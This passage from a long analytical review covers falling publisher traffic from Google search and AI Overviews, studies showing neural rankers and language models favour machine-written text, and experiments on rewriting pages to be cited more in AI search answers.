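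| Explanation | Position in results | Clicks at an unchanged position | Timing | Best test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals' optimisation | Falls on the queries those rivals target | Roughly stable | Follows the rivals' new or revised pages | Remove the rivals' pages and see whether the site recovers |
| A misfiring update | Falls across much of the site | Roughly stable | Sudden, at the time of an update | Ask experts to compare the old and new results without knowing which is which |
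| AI answers | Roughly stable | Fall | Begins when AI answers appear | Hide the AI answer from randomly chosen users |

The blind comparison matters because a sudden fall after an update doesn't prove that Google made a mistake, as it may have correctly decided that other pages were better. The first two explanations can also both be true, if an update gives more weight to signs of expertise that magazines have learned to imitate. HouseFresh is really complaining about this combination.

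AI answers can't explain HouseFresh's original collapse. Google rolled out AI Overviews broadly from mid-2024, when the site was already down to 200 visitors a day, although an experimental version existed earlier. Traffic plunged on March 9, 2024, during the ranking update, which points to Google's change. HouseFresh had ranked second for "best budget air purifiers" since May 2023, but after the update its article sat below advice posted on the question-and-answer site Quora in 2016. This also points to Google's change, because nobody had recently optimised the Quora post to outrank HouseFresh. But magazine lists rose above the article as well, and Navarro's view that the rule on third-party content "levelled the playing field" suggests that rivals' optimisation contributed.

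For losses since 2024, the evidence on AI answers is strong because Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran a randomised experiment. They recruited 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a desktop computer and had them install a browser extension for two weeks. For one group, the extension deleted AI Overviews as they appeared and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another group saw Google as usual. (A third had to use AI Mode, but many of its members dropped out or found ways around it.)

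On searches that triggered an AI Overview, people averaged 0.61 clicks on ordinary results when the extension hid the Overview and 0.38 when they could see it, a reduction of 38%. On other searches, the two groups clicked equally often, as expected if the Overview caused the difference. In a later account, Agarwal and Sen put the reduction at 39.8%. They also found no difference in how long people stayed on the sites they visited, contrary to Google's claim that AI Overviews send better visitors.

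A 40% reduction is serious for a publisher, but it would have cut HouseFresh's daily visitors from 4,000 to 2,400, not to 200. The figure is an average, and some sites will lose more because the effect was concentrated on the top three results and on searches where the Overview came first. But a site that has lost nine tenths of its traffic should probably check whether its rankings have also fallen.

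Observational figures are harder to interpret. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports that users clicked a result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. But the two sets of searches differ. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, found Overviews on 64.7% of queries phrased as questions and only 9.5% of the rest. Someone with a simple question may never have intended to click.

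The estimated loss is much smaller for Wikipedia. In *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*, Southern (2026) reports a University of Washington estimate that AI Overviews reduced Wikipedia's visits from search by about 5%, a measure that Google disputes. Part of the gap comes from what the researchers count. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) points out that data on all search visits include many searches that never displayed an Overview, which dilutes the effect.

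Broad counts of sites that lost traffic can't distinguish between the three explanations. HouseFresh's *Beware of the Google AI salesman and its cronies* reports that 79% of 507 publishers lost Google traffic between June 2023 and June 2025, based on Ahrefs's estimates. Google released several ranking updates and introduced AI Overviews during those two years. HouseFresh also drew many of the sites from a list of the most successful blogs, some of which would have declined anyway. Large recommendation sites lost visits too, so big brands crowding out small ones doesn't fully explain the losses. Growtika, a marketing firm, estimates a 73% fall for the personal finance site NerdWallet.

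Better data may be getting harder to collect. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites trade-press reports that since September 2026 Google has served altered results to software it suspects of tracking rankings. One tracker found altered results on 8% of its pages. Search Console avoids this problem, but it counts an appearance inside an AI Overview as an appearance in search, so a page can seem to be shown more often while its ordinary ranking falls.

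### What readers lose without a test

A buyer cannot tell whether an air purifier has removed fine particles from a bedroom, so someone who buys a bad one on a magazine's recommendation may use it for years without finding out.

*Better Homes & Gardens* chose the $360 Molekule Air Mini+ as its best purifier for small rooms. In HouseFresh's test, it took three times as long to clear smoke from the room as purifiers that cost a third as much. At top speed it produced 68 decibels, about as loud as a vacuum cleaner, and drew 50 watts, while some of the cheaper units drew no more than 21. Running it continuously at that speed for a year would use about 254 kilowatt-hours more than running a 21-watt unit. New filters cost $200 a year. At a 3% commission, a site earns $10.80 when a reader buys this purifier and $3.60 when a reader buys a better one for $120.

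These measurements come from one competitor and cover one product, chosen because it was bad, though Wirecutter also called it the worst purifier it had tested. They show how large the loss to readers can be, but not how often it happens. To estimate how often, someone would have to buy the top recommendations in many product categories and test them against cheaper alternatives.

Using a product for a long time does not replace measuring its performance. Worse on Purpose's *Where do you go for product reviews?* compares two reviews of the same air purifier. One reviewer kept it in a bedroom for six months and reported that things "smell much fresher". The other used a particle counter and found that the purifier took 51 minutes to do a job that a $99 model did in 40.

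AI answers can pass on the same untested claims. HouseFresh traced the product facts in AI Overviews about air purifiers and found that 43.1% came from manufacturers, either directly or through shop listings. Some Overviews recommended models that HouseFresh had invented. In their wider audit, Xu and colleagues found that the cited pages failed to support 11% of the claims in AI Overviews, but a summary that accurately repeats a manufacturer's untested claim would pass that check. Participants in Agarwal and Sen's experiment were equally satisfied with their searches with and without Overviews, but a survey after two weeks of searching can't show whether the products people choose work well.

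Readers also lose access to test results when search traffic no longer pays for the testing. Consumer Reports has lost traffic like other publishers, but its members' fees protect its revenue, according to What's New in Publishing's *Consumer Reports' Membership Model Shields Revenue as Traffic Declines*. RTINGS, which buys and tests products in 28 categories, took a similar route in March 2026 by putting its full test results behind a paywall. In *Revamping Our Membership Program* (2026), it blamed AI systems that reuse its results, often without credit, and falling clicks from Google.

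## Ranking models that favour machine-written text

A page can rise in search rankings without deliberate manipulation if the ranking model scores machine-written text above human-written text with the same meaning. Researchers call this source bias. A chatbot's paraphrase of a gardener's good page about lawn weeds could outrank the original, even if the person who published the paraphrase knew nothing about ranking models.

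### How a ranker compares a query with a page

Neural retrieval uses embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent meaning. A model called an encoder turns the query into one list, or vector, and each page into another of the same length. The search engine multiplies the query's list by each page's list, number by number, adds up the products, and ranks the pages from highest total to lowest.

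Real vectors often have 768 numbers, but three are enough to show how a bias can arise. Suppose the query about lawn weeds has the vector (2, 1, 0.5) and the gardener's page has (3, 1, 0). The page scores 2×3 + 1×1 + 0.5×0 = 7. The chatbot's paraphrase has the same meaning, so its first two numbers match the page's, but its third number, which reflects style, is 1. It scores 7.5 and outranks the original. The encoder learned to assign these numbers from examples, and nobody designed it to reward style. A real encoder spreads style over many numbers.

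Many encoders start as general language models, such as Google's BERT, which was trained to predict hidden words. Developers then fine-tune them on queries paired with relevant passages, usually from Microsoft's MS MARCO collection, so that each query's vector moves towards those of relevant passages and away from others. Older keyword rankers, such as BM25, instead count the words that a query and a page share and give rare words more weight.

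### The first measurements

*Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "source bias". The researchers started with two collections of human writing. SciFact has 5,183 abstracts of scientific papers and 300 test queries, and NQ320K has 109,739 Wikipedia passages and 7,830 test questions. Meta's Llama 2 rewrote every text without seeing the queries, and ChatGPT also rewrote the abstracts. The researchers then combined the originals and rewrites into one collection and ran the queries.

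The comparison is fair only if the rewrites kept the meaning. The researchers and their colleagues compared 50 pairs from each collection without knowing which version was the rewrite. A majority judged the two versions equally relevant to the query in all the SciFact pairs and 98% of the NQ320K pairs. A majority also judged them equally well written in 86% of the SciFact pairs and 90% of the NQ320K pairs.

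To measure the bias, Dai and colleagues scored each ranking twice, once counting only human texts as correct results and once counting only machine texts. The score, NDCG, runs from 0 to 1 and rises as correct results move up the list. They then calculated a relative difference:

Relative Δ = (H − M) / (½ × (H + M)) × 100%

H is the score for human text and M is the score for machine text. If H is 0.40 and M is 0.50, the difference is −0.10 and the average is 0.45, and dividing the first by the second gives −22%. A negative figure means machine text ranks higher. The table gives the results when only first place counts.

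| Ranker | SciFact, Llama 2 rewrites | SciFact, ChatGPT rewrites | NQ320K, Llama 2 rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF (keywords) | +25.6% | +30.5% | +70.5% |
| BM25 (keywords) | +23.9% | 0.0% | +16.5% |
| ANCE (neural) | −47.0% | −31.4% | −26.9% |
| BERM (neural) | −37.0% | −32.8% | −51.8% |
| TAS-B (neural) | −45.3% | −22.1% | −7.1% |
| Contriever (neural) | −25.5% | −31.6% | −22.6% |

In the −47% case, ANCE ranked a relevant machine rewrite first for 74 of the 300 queries and a relevant human original first for 46. The figure shrinks to −14.2% when the score covers the top five places, presumably because the original often ranks just below its rewrite. So the bias lowers a human-written page by perhaps one or two places, which matters most at the top of the results.

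Dai and colleagues also tested two re-rankers, slower models that reorder a list retrieved by another system. When monoT5 re-ranked 100 candidates retrieved by BM25, a keyword method, it put the machine version of a relevant abstract first about twice as often as the human one (a relative difference of −67.3%). A search engine that retrieves by keyword can therefore still favour machine-written text when it re-ranks the results.

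Keyword rankers mostly favoured the human originals, perhaps because people also wrote the queries and chose similar words. If so, human-written text may lose this advantage in AI search, where a language model writes many of the queries.

### Does predictable text score higher?

Dai and colleagues suggested that neural rankers find machine text easier to process because it is more predictable. The usual measure of predictability is perplexity:

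perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ)

Here n is the number of words and pᵢ is the probability that a language model gives to word i. If the model gives every word a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Language models tend to pick likely words, so their prose has low perplexity.

Wang, Dai and colleagues argue in *Perplexity Trap* (2025) that machine-written text gets higher scores because it has low perplexity, meaning that its words are easy for a language model to predict. They had Llama 2 rewrite texts at different temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks words. Lower temperatures produced more predictable text, and the retrieval model ANCE gave that text higher relevance scores. The correlation between average perplexity and average score was below −0.8 on each of three datasets. Human annotators found few differences in quality between the versions.

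They also estimated perplexity's effect on relevance scores with a two-stage regression, which predicts a text's perplexity from whether a human or a machine wrote it, then predicts its relevance score from that predicted perplexity. This amounts to dividing the score gap between machine and human texts by their perplexity gap. The method therefore attributes the whole score gap to perplexity, even if the real cause is something else about machine text, such as tidier structure. Even so, the effect was statistically significant in only 10 of 18 combinations of ranker and dataset.

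Their third argument is a proof that, under simplifying assumptions, any change to a page's vector that makes the text more predictable also raises its relevance score. One assumption is that fine-tuning leaves a model's ability to predict words intact. If the proof carries over to real rankers, those that model language better should be both more accurate and more biased.

Xion and Nejdl (2026) tested the theory more directly in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*. They measured perplexity with each ranker's own encoder and checked, for pairs of human-written and machine-written versions, whether the more predictable version scored higher. It did about half the time, as expected by chance, and only 42.2% of the time in one case. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, found correlations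 of −0.021 to −0.033 between perplexity and score across 57.6 million query-document pairs, which means perplexity accounts for at most about 0.1% of the variation in scores.

A weak effect can still decide which of two versions of a page ranks higher, because both have the same meaning, but Xion and Nejdl tested exactly such pairs. The temperature experiment is still hard for the sceptics to explain, although temperature may change other features of a text along with its perplexity. Low perplexity is probably a common sign of machine text rather than the main reason these rankers favour it.

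### Bias learned from training data

The four neural retrievers in Dai and colleagues' table had all been fine-tuned on MS MARCO, so the results couldn't separate the effect of the model from that of its training. Xion and Nejdl therefore tested models before and after fine-tuning. On SciFact, Contriever favoured human text by 19.9% before tuning on MS MARCO and machine text by 25.5% afterwards. Other untuned models were erratic. E5, for example, strongly favoured machine text on SciFact (by 117.2%) but human text on NQ320K (by 51.0%).

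Xion and Nejdl conclude that tuning on MS MARCO consistently shifts rankings towards machine text, but their figures are less consistent. Across four models and two collections, machine text came out ahead after tuning in seven of eight comparisons, but in three of the eight the untuned model had favoured it far more strongly. Some tuned models also retrieved so poorly that the percentages are based on very few queries. One result of −75.9% comes from 20 queries with a machine text in first place and nine with a human one.

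Huang and colleagues ran a larger test, with 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. They compared how many of the top five places went to human and machine texts, giving higher places more weight. The five retrievers trained mainly on queries with labelled relevant passages favoured machine text on every dataset, although nine of the 70 differences could be due to chance. Making the machine texts longer did not remove the preference.

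General-purpose embedding models, which learn from a wider mix of data, differ in which kind of text they favour. GTE favoured machine text on 13 of the 14 datasets, and BCE favoured human text on 12. The title of the 2023 paper, which says that neural retrievers are biased towards machine text, is therefore too broad.

Huang and colleagues also tuned three untuned retrievers on MS MARCO. The tuned models favoured machine text in 38 of 42 comparisons, but here too some had started with a much stronger preference for it. Both sets of results suggest that tuning on MS MARCO moves rankers towards a moderate preference for machine text, whether they start above or below that level.

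The reason seems to be that the passages labelled relevant in the collection resemble machine-written text. Huang and colleagues found that these passages were more predictable than the rest and used slightly rarer words. Machine rewrites differ from their human originals in the same two ways. In the three-number example, an encoder trained on such passages would learn to give the third number some weight, because it tended to be larger for relevant passages. In real vectors, the researchers found that the average shift from human to machine text points partly in the same direction as the shift from other passages to relevant ones.

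An encoder is trained on both right and wrong answers, and developers usually pick the wrong ones from the whole collection. Huang and colleagues instead used only passages that were right answers to other queries, so the right and wrong answers were about equally polished. Machine text's average lead in the top five fell from 10.9 percentage points to 2.3. The change also made the wrong answers easier to spot, so polish may not explain the whole drop.

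Training on other collections can produce the opposite preference. All four of Xion and Nejdl's models favoured human text, by 32.6% to 96.4%, after tuning on the human passages of NQ320K. When the same models were tuned on Llama 2's rewrites of those passages, three of the four favoured machine text. About a quarter of web pages now contain some AI text, so developers who gather new training data from the web could strengthen the bias without noticing.

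### Corrections and their cost

Dai and colleagues trained the ranker with an adjustable penalty for scoring a machine-written version above its human original. A strong penalty made the ranker favour human-written text, and accuracy on human-written abstracts held steady or improved. The drawback is that the search provider has to generate machine-written versions of its training texts and retrain the ranker.

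Wang and colleagues instead adjust each score after the ranker has produced it:

corrected score = original score − β × perplexity

The number β is the estimated effect of perplexity, calculated from only 128 training samples. It is usually negative, so the formula gives unpredictable text a bonus. The correction mostly lowered accuracy by less than two points out of 100, but a BERT ranker lost almost eight on a collection of COVID-19 research, falling from 53.7 to 45.9. The correction can also overshoot. On a collection of scientific articles, it moved ANCE from nearly neutral (−1.6%) to favouring human text by 26.3%. If a search engine adopted the formula, garbled text would also get the bonus, which spammers could easily exploit.

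Huang and colleagues' method also avoids retraining. They estimate the direction in which machine text differs from human text and remove the component in that direction from every page's vector. In the three-number example, this deletes the third number, and both pages score 7. Across five datasets, the method left between 10% and 67% of the original bias, depending on the ranker. Their other remedy, changing the wrong answers used in training, made the ranker less accurate.

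It is debatable whether search providers should correct the bias. Dai and colleagues concede that a user with a good answer may not care who wrote it. They argue for correcting the bias mainly so that the people who supply the content get credit and keep supplying it.

### Language models choosing between descriptions

In AI search, a language model also reads the retrieved pages and decides which to use or recommend. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, *PNAS*, 2025) tested whether models at this stage favour machine-written text too. It used 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, each with one human-written description and one from each of five models.

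For the products, GPT-4 reduced the human description to a list of features, and the models wrote new descriptions from the list. The researchers then gave a model both descriptions of a product and asked it to recommend one. They repeated each choice with the order reversed, because some models tend to pick whichever description comes first, as Llama 3.1 did 73% of the time on products. A model that always picked the first description would choose the machine-written one half the time, so this tendency hides a preference for either kind of text more often than it produces a false one.

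Machine-written text may be better than human-written text, so the researchers also asked people to choose without telling them who wrote each text. They counted the models' preference for machine text as bias only to the extent that models chose it more often than people did.

| Item | Writer of the machine text | Models chose machine text | People chose machine text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
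| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

The gap is large for products and modest or absent elsewhere. The film test is the least well controlled, because the models wrote their summaries from only a title and a year and may have included different facts. Only 13 people took part, six for each kind of item, and they were research assistants, not shoppers. The product result is interesting, but the sample is too small to show how far models' choices differ from those of real customers.

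Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, objected that models may be responding to style rather than authorship, and that human descriptions might be less polished. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, answered that sellers often hire professionals to write product descriptions and that academics put great effort into their abstracts. They accepted that style could be the cause, but argued that a model still errs if it treats a description's style as evidence about the product.

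Both sides have a point. If ranking models respond to style, a publisher can get the same benefit from a person who learns to write in that style, without using a language model. A human panel can't fully settle whether the preference is an error, because people also have tastes in prose that are unrelated to the quality of the product described.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) re-analysed the study's 21,828 valid choices to check whether models favour their own writing over that of other models. On average, a model chose its own text 1.9 percentage points more often than its general habits predicted, with an uncertainty range from −0.8 to 4.6, which is consistent with no self-preference. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI engines describe brands, but the calculation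 uses public data that anyone can check.

If the models share a preference, a publisher can write one version for every assistant, instead of the separate versions that self-preference would have required. However, Żatuchin limits the result to the five models, which all date from 2024 or earlier. The re-analysis also cites research that found no self-preference when models answered factual questions from retrieved pages.

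### What publishers who write their own text stand to lose

The ANCE result on SciFact is a bad case. Human and machine versions of relevant abstracts ranked first 120 times in total. An unbiased ranker would have put each side first about 60 times, but the human originals ranked first 46 times, or 23% fewer. A publisher would face a loss like that only when competing with a close paraphrase of its own page. Most rival pages differ in content, so a small reward for style changes their order less often.

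Laboratory rankers also use only the text, whereas Google and Bing add links and other evidence. In He and Govindan's study of Bing, sites with mostly machine-written text ranked almost level with the rest, so any advantage from style was not enough to put them ahead. Style could still help, because those sites may have been worse or had fewer links. A search provider could test this by repeating Dai and colleagues' experiment on its own ranker, with a few thousand pages and their paraphrases.

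Laurito and colleagues warn of a "gate tax", in which people would have to pay for a language model's help just to avoid losing out to those who use one. For a web page, the tax is now tiny, since a model can rewrite a thousand words for less than a cent. The greater burden is checking the rewrite. If the model changes a gardener's "kills young weeds" to "kills weeds" and the gardener doesn't notice, the page ranks higher but is less accurate. Writers who value their own style, or who would rather not use a model, lose visibility.

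The bias would most hurt publishers whose pages are expensive to research and easy to paraphrase. A site that spends 30 hours testing an air purifier might publish its findings in a thousand-word review, which another site can have a model reword for under a cent. A ranker with this bias would slightly favour the copy.

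## Rewriting pages to be cited in AI answers

Publishers can benefit from a ranker's accidental preference for machine-written text, but they can also rewrite a page specifically to make AI answers cite it more, a practice called generative engine optimisation (GEO). Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) named the practice in *GEO* and reported that it can raise a page's visibility by "up to 40%". As Martinez notes, people often repeat this figure as a promise of ranking highly in ChatGPT, but the researchers never tested whether a search would find the rewritten page.

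### The 2023 experiment

Aggarwal and colleagues collected 10,000 queries, about 80% of them requests for information, and saved the text of the top five Google results for each. They ran their main tests on 1,000 of these queries. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 each query with its five pages and had it write an answer, citing its sources after each sentence. GPT-3.5 wrote five answers per query because its answers varied. The researchers then picked one of the five pages at random, had GPT-3.5 rewrite it, and generated the answers again with the new version in place of the old.

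"GEO: Generative Engine Optimization" tests nine ways of rewriting a page. Three add quotations, statistics or references. Three make the writing more fluent, simpler or more authoritative. Two add technical or unusual words, and one adds keywords from the query, an old practice known as keyword stuffing.

Their main measure, position-adjusted word count, is the share of an answer that cites a page, with earlier sentences counting for more:

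score = Σ (words in sentence × e^(−position ÷ number of sentences)) ÷ words in the whole answer

The sum covers the sentences that cite the page, and pages cited in the same sentence split its words equally. The researchers then rescale the scores so that the five pages' shares add up to 100%. Suppose an answer about lawn weeds has four sentences of 20 words, and each cites a different page. The sentences' weights, in order, are 0.78, 0.61, 0.47 and 0.37. After rescaling, the page cited in the first sentence has a share of 35%, the page cited in the last has 17%, and the fifth page, which the answer never cites, has 0%. The researchers chose this weighting because people click less on results further down a search page, but they did not measure which parts of an AI answer people read.

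Before rewriting, the chosen page had an average share of 19.3%, close to the 20% that an even split would give. Adding quotations raised it to 27.2%, a gain of 7.9 percentage points, or 41% of the starting share. This is the source of the "up to 40%" figure. GPT-3.5 also rated how prominent and influential each source was, and the best gain on that measure was 28%. Neither figure estimates how many more readers a page would get.

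The paper reports no check on whether the added material was true. In one example, GPT-3.5 credited a statement about Swiss chocolate to a survey by "The International Chocolate Consumption Research Group", and the page's visibility rose by 132%. In another, it inserted "a staggering 70% increase" in the use of robots, and visibility rose by 66%. A publisher who invents evidence like this fails Martinez's test of authenticity but would score as well in the experiment as one who finds a real survey.

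Aggarwal and colleagues also rewrote all five pages at once. When they added references, the page that Google had ranked fifth gained 115% on average, while the top-ranked page lost 30%. Adding quotations or statistics had similar effects. These percentages may exaggerate the change, because a low-ranked page usually starts with a smaller share of the answer. If the top page starts with 35% and the fifth with 8%, they end with about 24% and 17%, so the top page still leads.

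A smaller test used Perplexity, a commercial AI search engine. Perplexity doesn't let users choose which web pages it reads, so the researchers uploaded the pages as files and had it answer from those alone. Over 200 queries, adding quotations raised the average share from 24.1% to 29.1%, while keyword stuffing lowered it to 21.9%. Adding references raised the share to 26.8% but lowered the rating of prominence and influence from 24.7 to 19.0. The effect of quotations is therefore not limited to GPT-3.5, but the test doesn't show that Perplexity would have found the pages on its own.

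The researchers did not measure how rewriting a page affects its search ranking. They thought the effect would probably be small, because rewriting doesn't change the page's links or domain name.

### The same methods on newer models

Two later teams repeated the experiment with newer models, using the nine methods as a baseline for their own systems. In *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025), Wu, Zhong and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite five archived web pages per query. In *Think Before Writing* (2026), Liu and Xu added a machine-written advertisement to five Google results and had GPT-4o-mini write the answers. They also applied the methods to existing human-written pages. The table shows how much each method changed a page's share, relative to its starting share.

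| What the rewrite adds or changes | Aggarwal and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | Wu and colleagues, Gemini | Liu and Xu, human-written pages | Liu and Xu, machine-written adverts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations | +41% | +19% | +7% | −17% |
| Statistics | +31% | +2% | +12% | −8% |
| Fluency | +28% | +22% | +8% | −12% |
| References | +27% | +10% | +6% | −12% |
| Technical terms | +18% | +9% | +2% | −11% |
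| Simpler language | +14% | +8% | +1% | −17% |
| Authoritative tone | +10% | +14% | +3% | −10% |
| Unusual words | +6% | −1% | −13% | −18% |
| Keywords | −8% | −7% | +4% | −12% |

Most of the methods still help human-written pages, but usually by much less than in 2023. All nine made the adverts less visible, and the same happened when Gemini or Alibaba's Qwen-plus wrote the answers. Liu and Xu suggest that an already fluent page gains little from rewriting and becomes repetitive. If they are right, these simple methods will become less useful as more publishers draft their pages with language models.

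### Competing pages and places in the answer

In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) instead measured where a page falls in the order in which the answer cites its sources. Their benchmark has more than 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents, and covers two tasks, recommending products (retail goods, video games and books) and answering questions (from general web pages, news and debates). They tested methods from the 2023 paper and two of their own. One combines the earlier methods in a single rewrite, and the other puts a summary at the top of the page to guide the language model.

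They counted 54 combinations of method and subject area and found a statistically significant improvement in only three. The count assumes nine methods, although the results list ten. The summary helped with retail goods and video games, and the combined rewrite helped with retail goods. No method from the 2023 paper produced a significant improvement by itself. No improvement was significant for question answering, or when Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the answers.

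Even the best method, the summary, moved retail pages up by only 0.36 places on average. It raised 26% of them, lowered 13% and left 61% where they were. By comparison, pages rose 2.77 places when the researchers put them first in the list that the model received. Some methods moved pages down. Adding statistics, for example, lowered them by 0.80 places on debate questions.

A nonsignificant result doesn't prove that a method has no effect. But with 500 retail queries, the margin of error is only about a tenth of a place either way, so the test is unlikely to have missed a large benefit for those queries.

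Puerto and colleagues also varied how many of the competing pages used the same method. The gain was largest for a lone adopter, and the average gain shrank steadily towards zero as others joined in. A average gain near zero is almost inevitable when all ten pages use the method, since they can't all move up, but the gain starts to shrink well before that. A publisher therefore can't assume that a result from a test with one adopter will hold once rivals use the method too.

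The researchers attribute their disagreement with the 2023 paper to the choice of measure. This is plausible, because a page can fill more of an answer without the model citing it any earlier. They also argue that the 2023 results show little benefit once position counts, but the figures don't support this, since quotations raised the plain word share by 43% and the position-adjusted share by 41%. The newer models and the wider range of tasks probably also explain some of the difference.

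### When a search has to find the page

In all these experiments, the researchers hand the pages to the model. For *SAGEO Arena*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) instead built a small search engine with 171,003 web pages. For each query, the keyword method BM25 retrieves 100 passages, a language model re-ranks them, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini writes an answer from the top ten. The researchers ran 2,700 queries and picked one page that had reached GPT-5-mini for each. A model rewrote that page without seeing the query, and the researchers put the new version in the index and ran the search again.

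They tested eight of the 2023 methods, all eight combined, and AutoGEO, a system by Wu and colleagues that rewrites pages using rules learned from an engine's behaviour. On average, rewriting the body text lowered a page's chance of ranking in the top 20 at the retrieval stage from 58% to 53%, and its chance of being cited from 50% to 47%. Some rewrites replaced ordinary words with ones few people would search for, such as "alimentary routines" for "eating" and "somnolence" for "sleeping". The 2023 team's guess that rewriting would not affect search rankings was wrong, at least for this engine.

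These losses are compatible with the earlier gains because, as the citation formula implies, a page can lose more in the search than it gains once the model reads it. Dividing the overall citation rate that Kim and colleagues report by the share of pages that reached the model separates the two effects:

| Version of the page | Reached the model | Cited overall | Cited, if it reached the model |
|---|---|---|---|
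| Original | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Body text rewritten, average of ten methods | 84% | 47% | 56% |
| Body text rewritten by AutoGEO | 58% | 39% | 67% |

AutoGEO's rewrites did much better than the originals when they reached the model, but 42% of them never reached it. The earlier experiments measured only what the last column shows. Those figures probably overstate the benefit of rewriting somewhat, because the pages that get through the search may be more relevant, and the model would have cited them more often anyway.

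The design also exaggerates the losses. Every page in the test started in the top ten, so a rewrite could only keep it there or push it out. A fairer test would include pages ranked just below the cut-off, since a good rewrite might lift some of them into the top ten.

The losses also depend on the retriever. When Kim and colleagues replaced BM25 with a retriever that compares embeddings, the average loss at the retrieval stage shrank from 9% to 2%, and AutoGEO's from 36% to 2%. Combining the two retrievers gave losses of 5% and 7%, respectively. Rewriting the body text still didn't help pages get retrieved, but the large losses seem to be mostly a problem with keyword search.

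Pages did better at the retrieval stage when the researchers left the body text unchanged and rewrote the title, the headings, the short description for search results and the machine-readable labels in the page's code. This raised the chance of a top-20 place from 58% to 71%, and the citation rate from 50% to 52%. One title changed from "Panel Clarifies Advice" to "IOM Panel Clarifies Vitamin D Guidance", which also helps readers. The benefit may be smaller on other engines, because this one gives each of these fields as much weight as a passage of body text.

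Kim and colleagues based a method on these findings. It puts important names and numbers in the title and description, moves the main claim to the start of the text, and leaves good passages alone. The citation rate rose to 58%, but they had developed the method by studying results from the same benchmark, so it still needs to be tested on other pages and queries.

Sellers in particular have reason to be cautious. Every method Kim and colleagues compared lowered the citation rate on shopping queries, whereas all three significant gains in C-SEO Bench were for products. The studies differ in their pages, models and measures, so it's hard to say which result would hold for a real shop.

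### Rules learned from the engine

AutoGEO gets its rules by studying which pages an engine uses. For each training query, it takes the two pages whose shares of the answer differ most and prompts a language model to explain the difference. The model then condenses thousands of these explanations into a short list of rules, such as covering every important aspect of the topic. Finally, a model rewrites pages to follow the list.

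With Gemini writing the answers, Wu and colleagues' method, AutoGEO, raised a page's average share of the answer on the 2023 benchmark from 19.4% to 34.9%. The best older method reached 23.7%. AutoGEO's gain was smaller with GPT-4o-mini (from 20.7% to 26.7%) and Claude 3 Haiku (from 19.3% to 22.3%). The researchers report an average improvement of about 36% across all their tests. They also trained a small model to do the rewriting at 0.7% of the cost, and it reached 27.1% with Gemini.

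The rules for different engines overlapped by 79% to 84%, but the rules for shopping and general questions overlapped by only 35% to 40%. Shopping answers, for instance, favoured pages with step-by-step instructions. A publisher can therefore probably use one rewrite for several engines, but probably needs different rules for different subjects.

Wu and colleagues say that the answers remained as good as before. Their own measurements mostly support this. One exception was a score for how faithfully Claude's answers used their sources, which fell from 96.5 to 85.0 on a set of research questions.

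FeatGEO, the system by Liu and Xu, first describes a page with 13 numbers, which set features such as how many statistics, quotations and headings it should have. A language model then writes a page to match. The system tries eight descriptions, keeps the ones that score best on visibility and quality, varies them and repeats the process for eight rounds. It tests each description five times, so one page takes about 320 tests.

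This raised the advert's share of the answer from 13.3% to 18.3% with GPT-4o-mini (a 37% gain), from 8.9% to 15.4% with Gemini (73%) and from 5.2% to 10.2% with Qwen-plus (96%). An even split among six pages would give each about 17%, so the optimised advert still got less than an even share with Gemini and Qwen-plus. FeatGEO tests its drafts on the engine, whereas the 2023 methods edit a page once without feedback, and this probably accounts for part of its lead.

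The adverts are a poor example for honest publishers to follow. The language model's instructions are to suggest a brand name and include "authentic-sounding quotes", impressive statistics and warnings that the offer ends soon. Other language models then rate the quality, and nobody checks the facts. An honest publisher could use the same system with real evidence, but the experiment doesn't show how well that would work.

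Liu and Xu acknowledge that they assume the page has already reached the model. Wu and colleagues also assume this in their experiments, and AutoGEO's rewrites did badly when Kim and colleagues tested them without that assumption.

### Evidence from live engines

Publishers want visits and sales, and few researchers have measured whether GEO brings them. Martinez describes two studies that tried.

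Watanabe and Nakayashiki analysed the visitor logs of a single website that had revised some of its pages for AI search. Total visits from ChatGPT rose 5.7-fold, but visits to the unrevised pages also rose 3.5-fold as ChatGPT grew. After allowing for this growth, they estimated that the revisions had multiplied visits by 1.82, with an uncertainty range from 1.31 to 2.54. They also ran a placebo check, in which they looked for similar jumps at times when nothing had changed. It gave a p-value of 0.16, which means a jump this large could fairly easily be chance.

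The other study comes from Pinterest, which reported 20% more traffic than a control group after it introduced a system of AI agents for this purpose. Pinterest gave too little detail about the groups, the changes and the uncertainty for outsiders to judge the result.

A proper test would need many repetitions. In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT's website 80 questions, 20 times each. With the GPT-5.5 Instant model, ChatGPT retrieved about 23 main pages per run and cited about 6.5. Of all the pages it retrieved for a question, 44.5% appeared in only one of the 20 runs and 7.7% appeared in at least 14.

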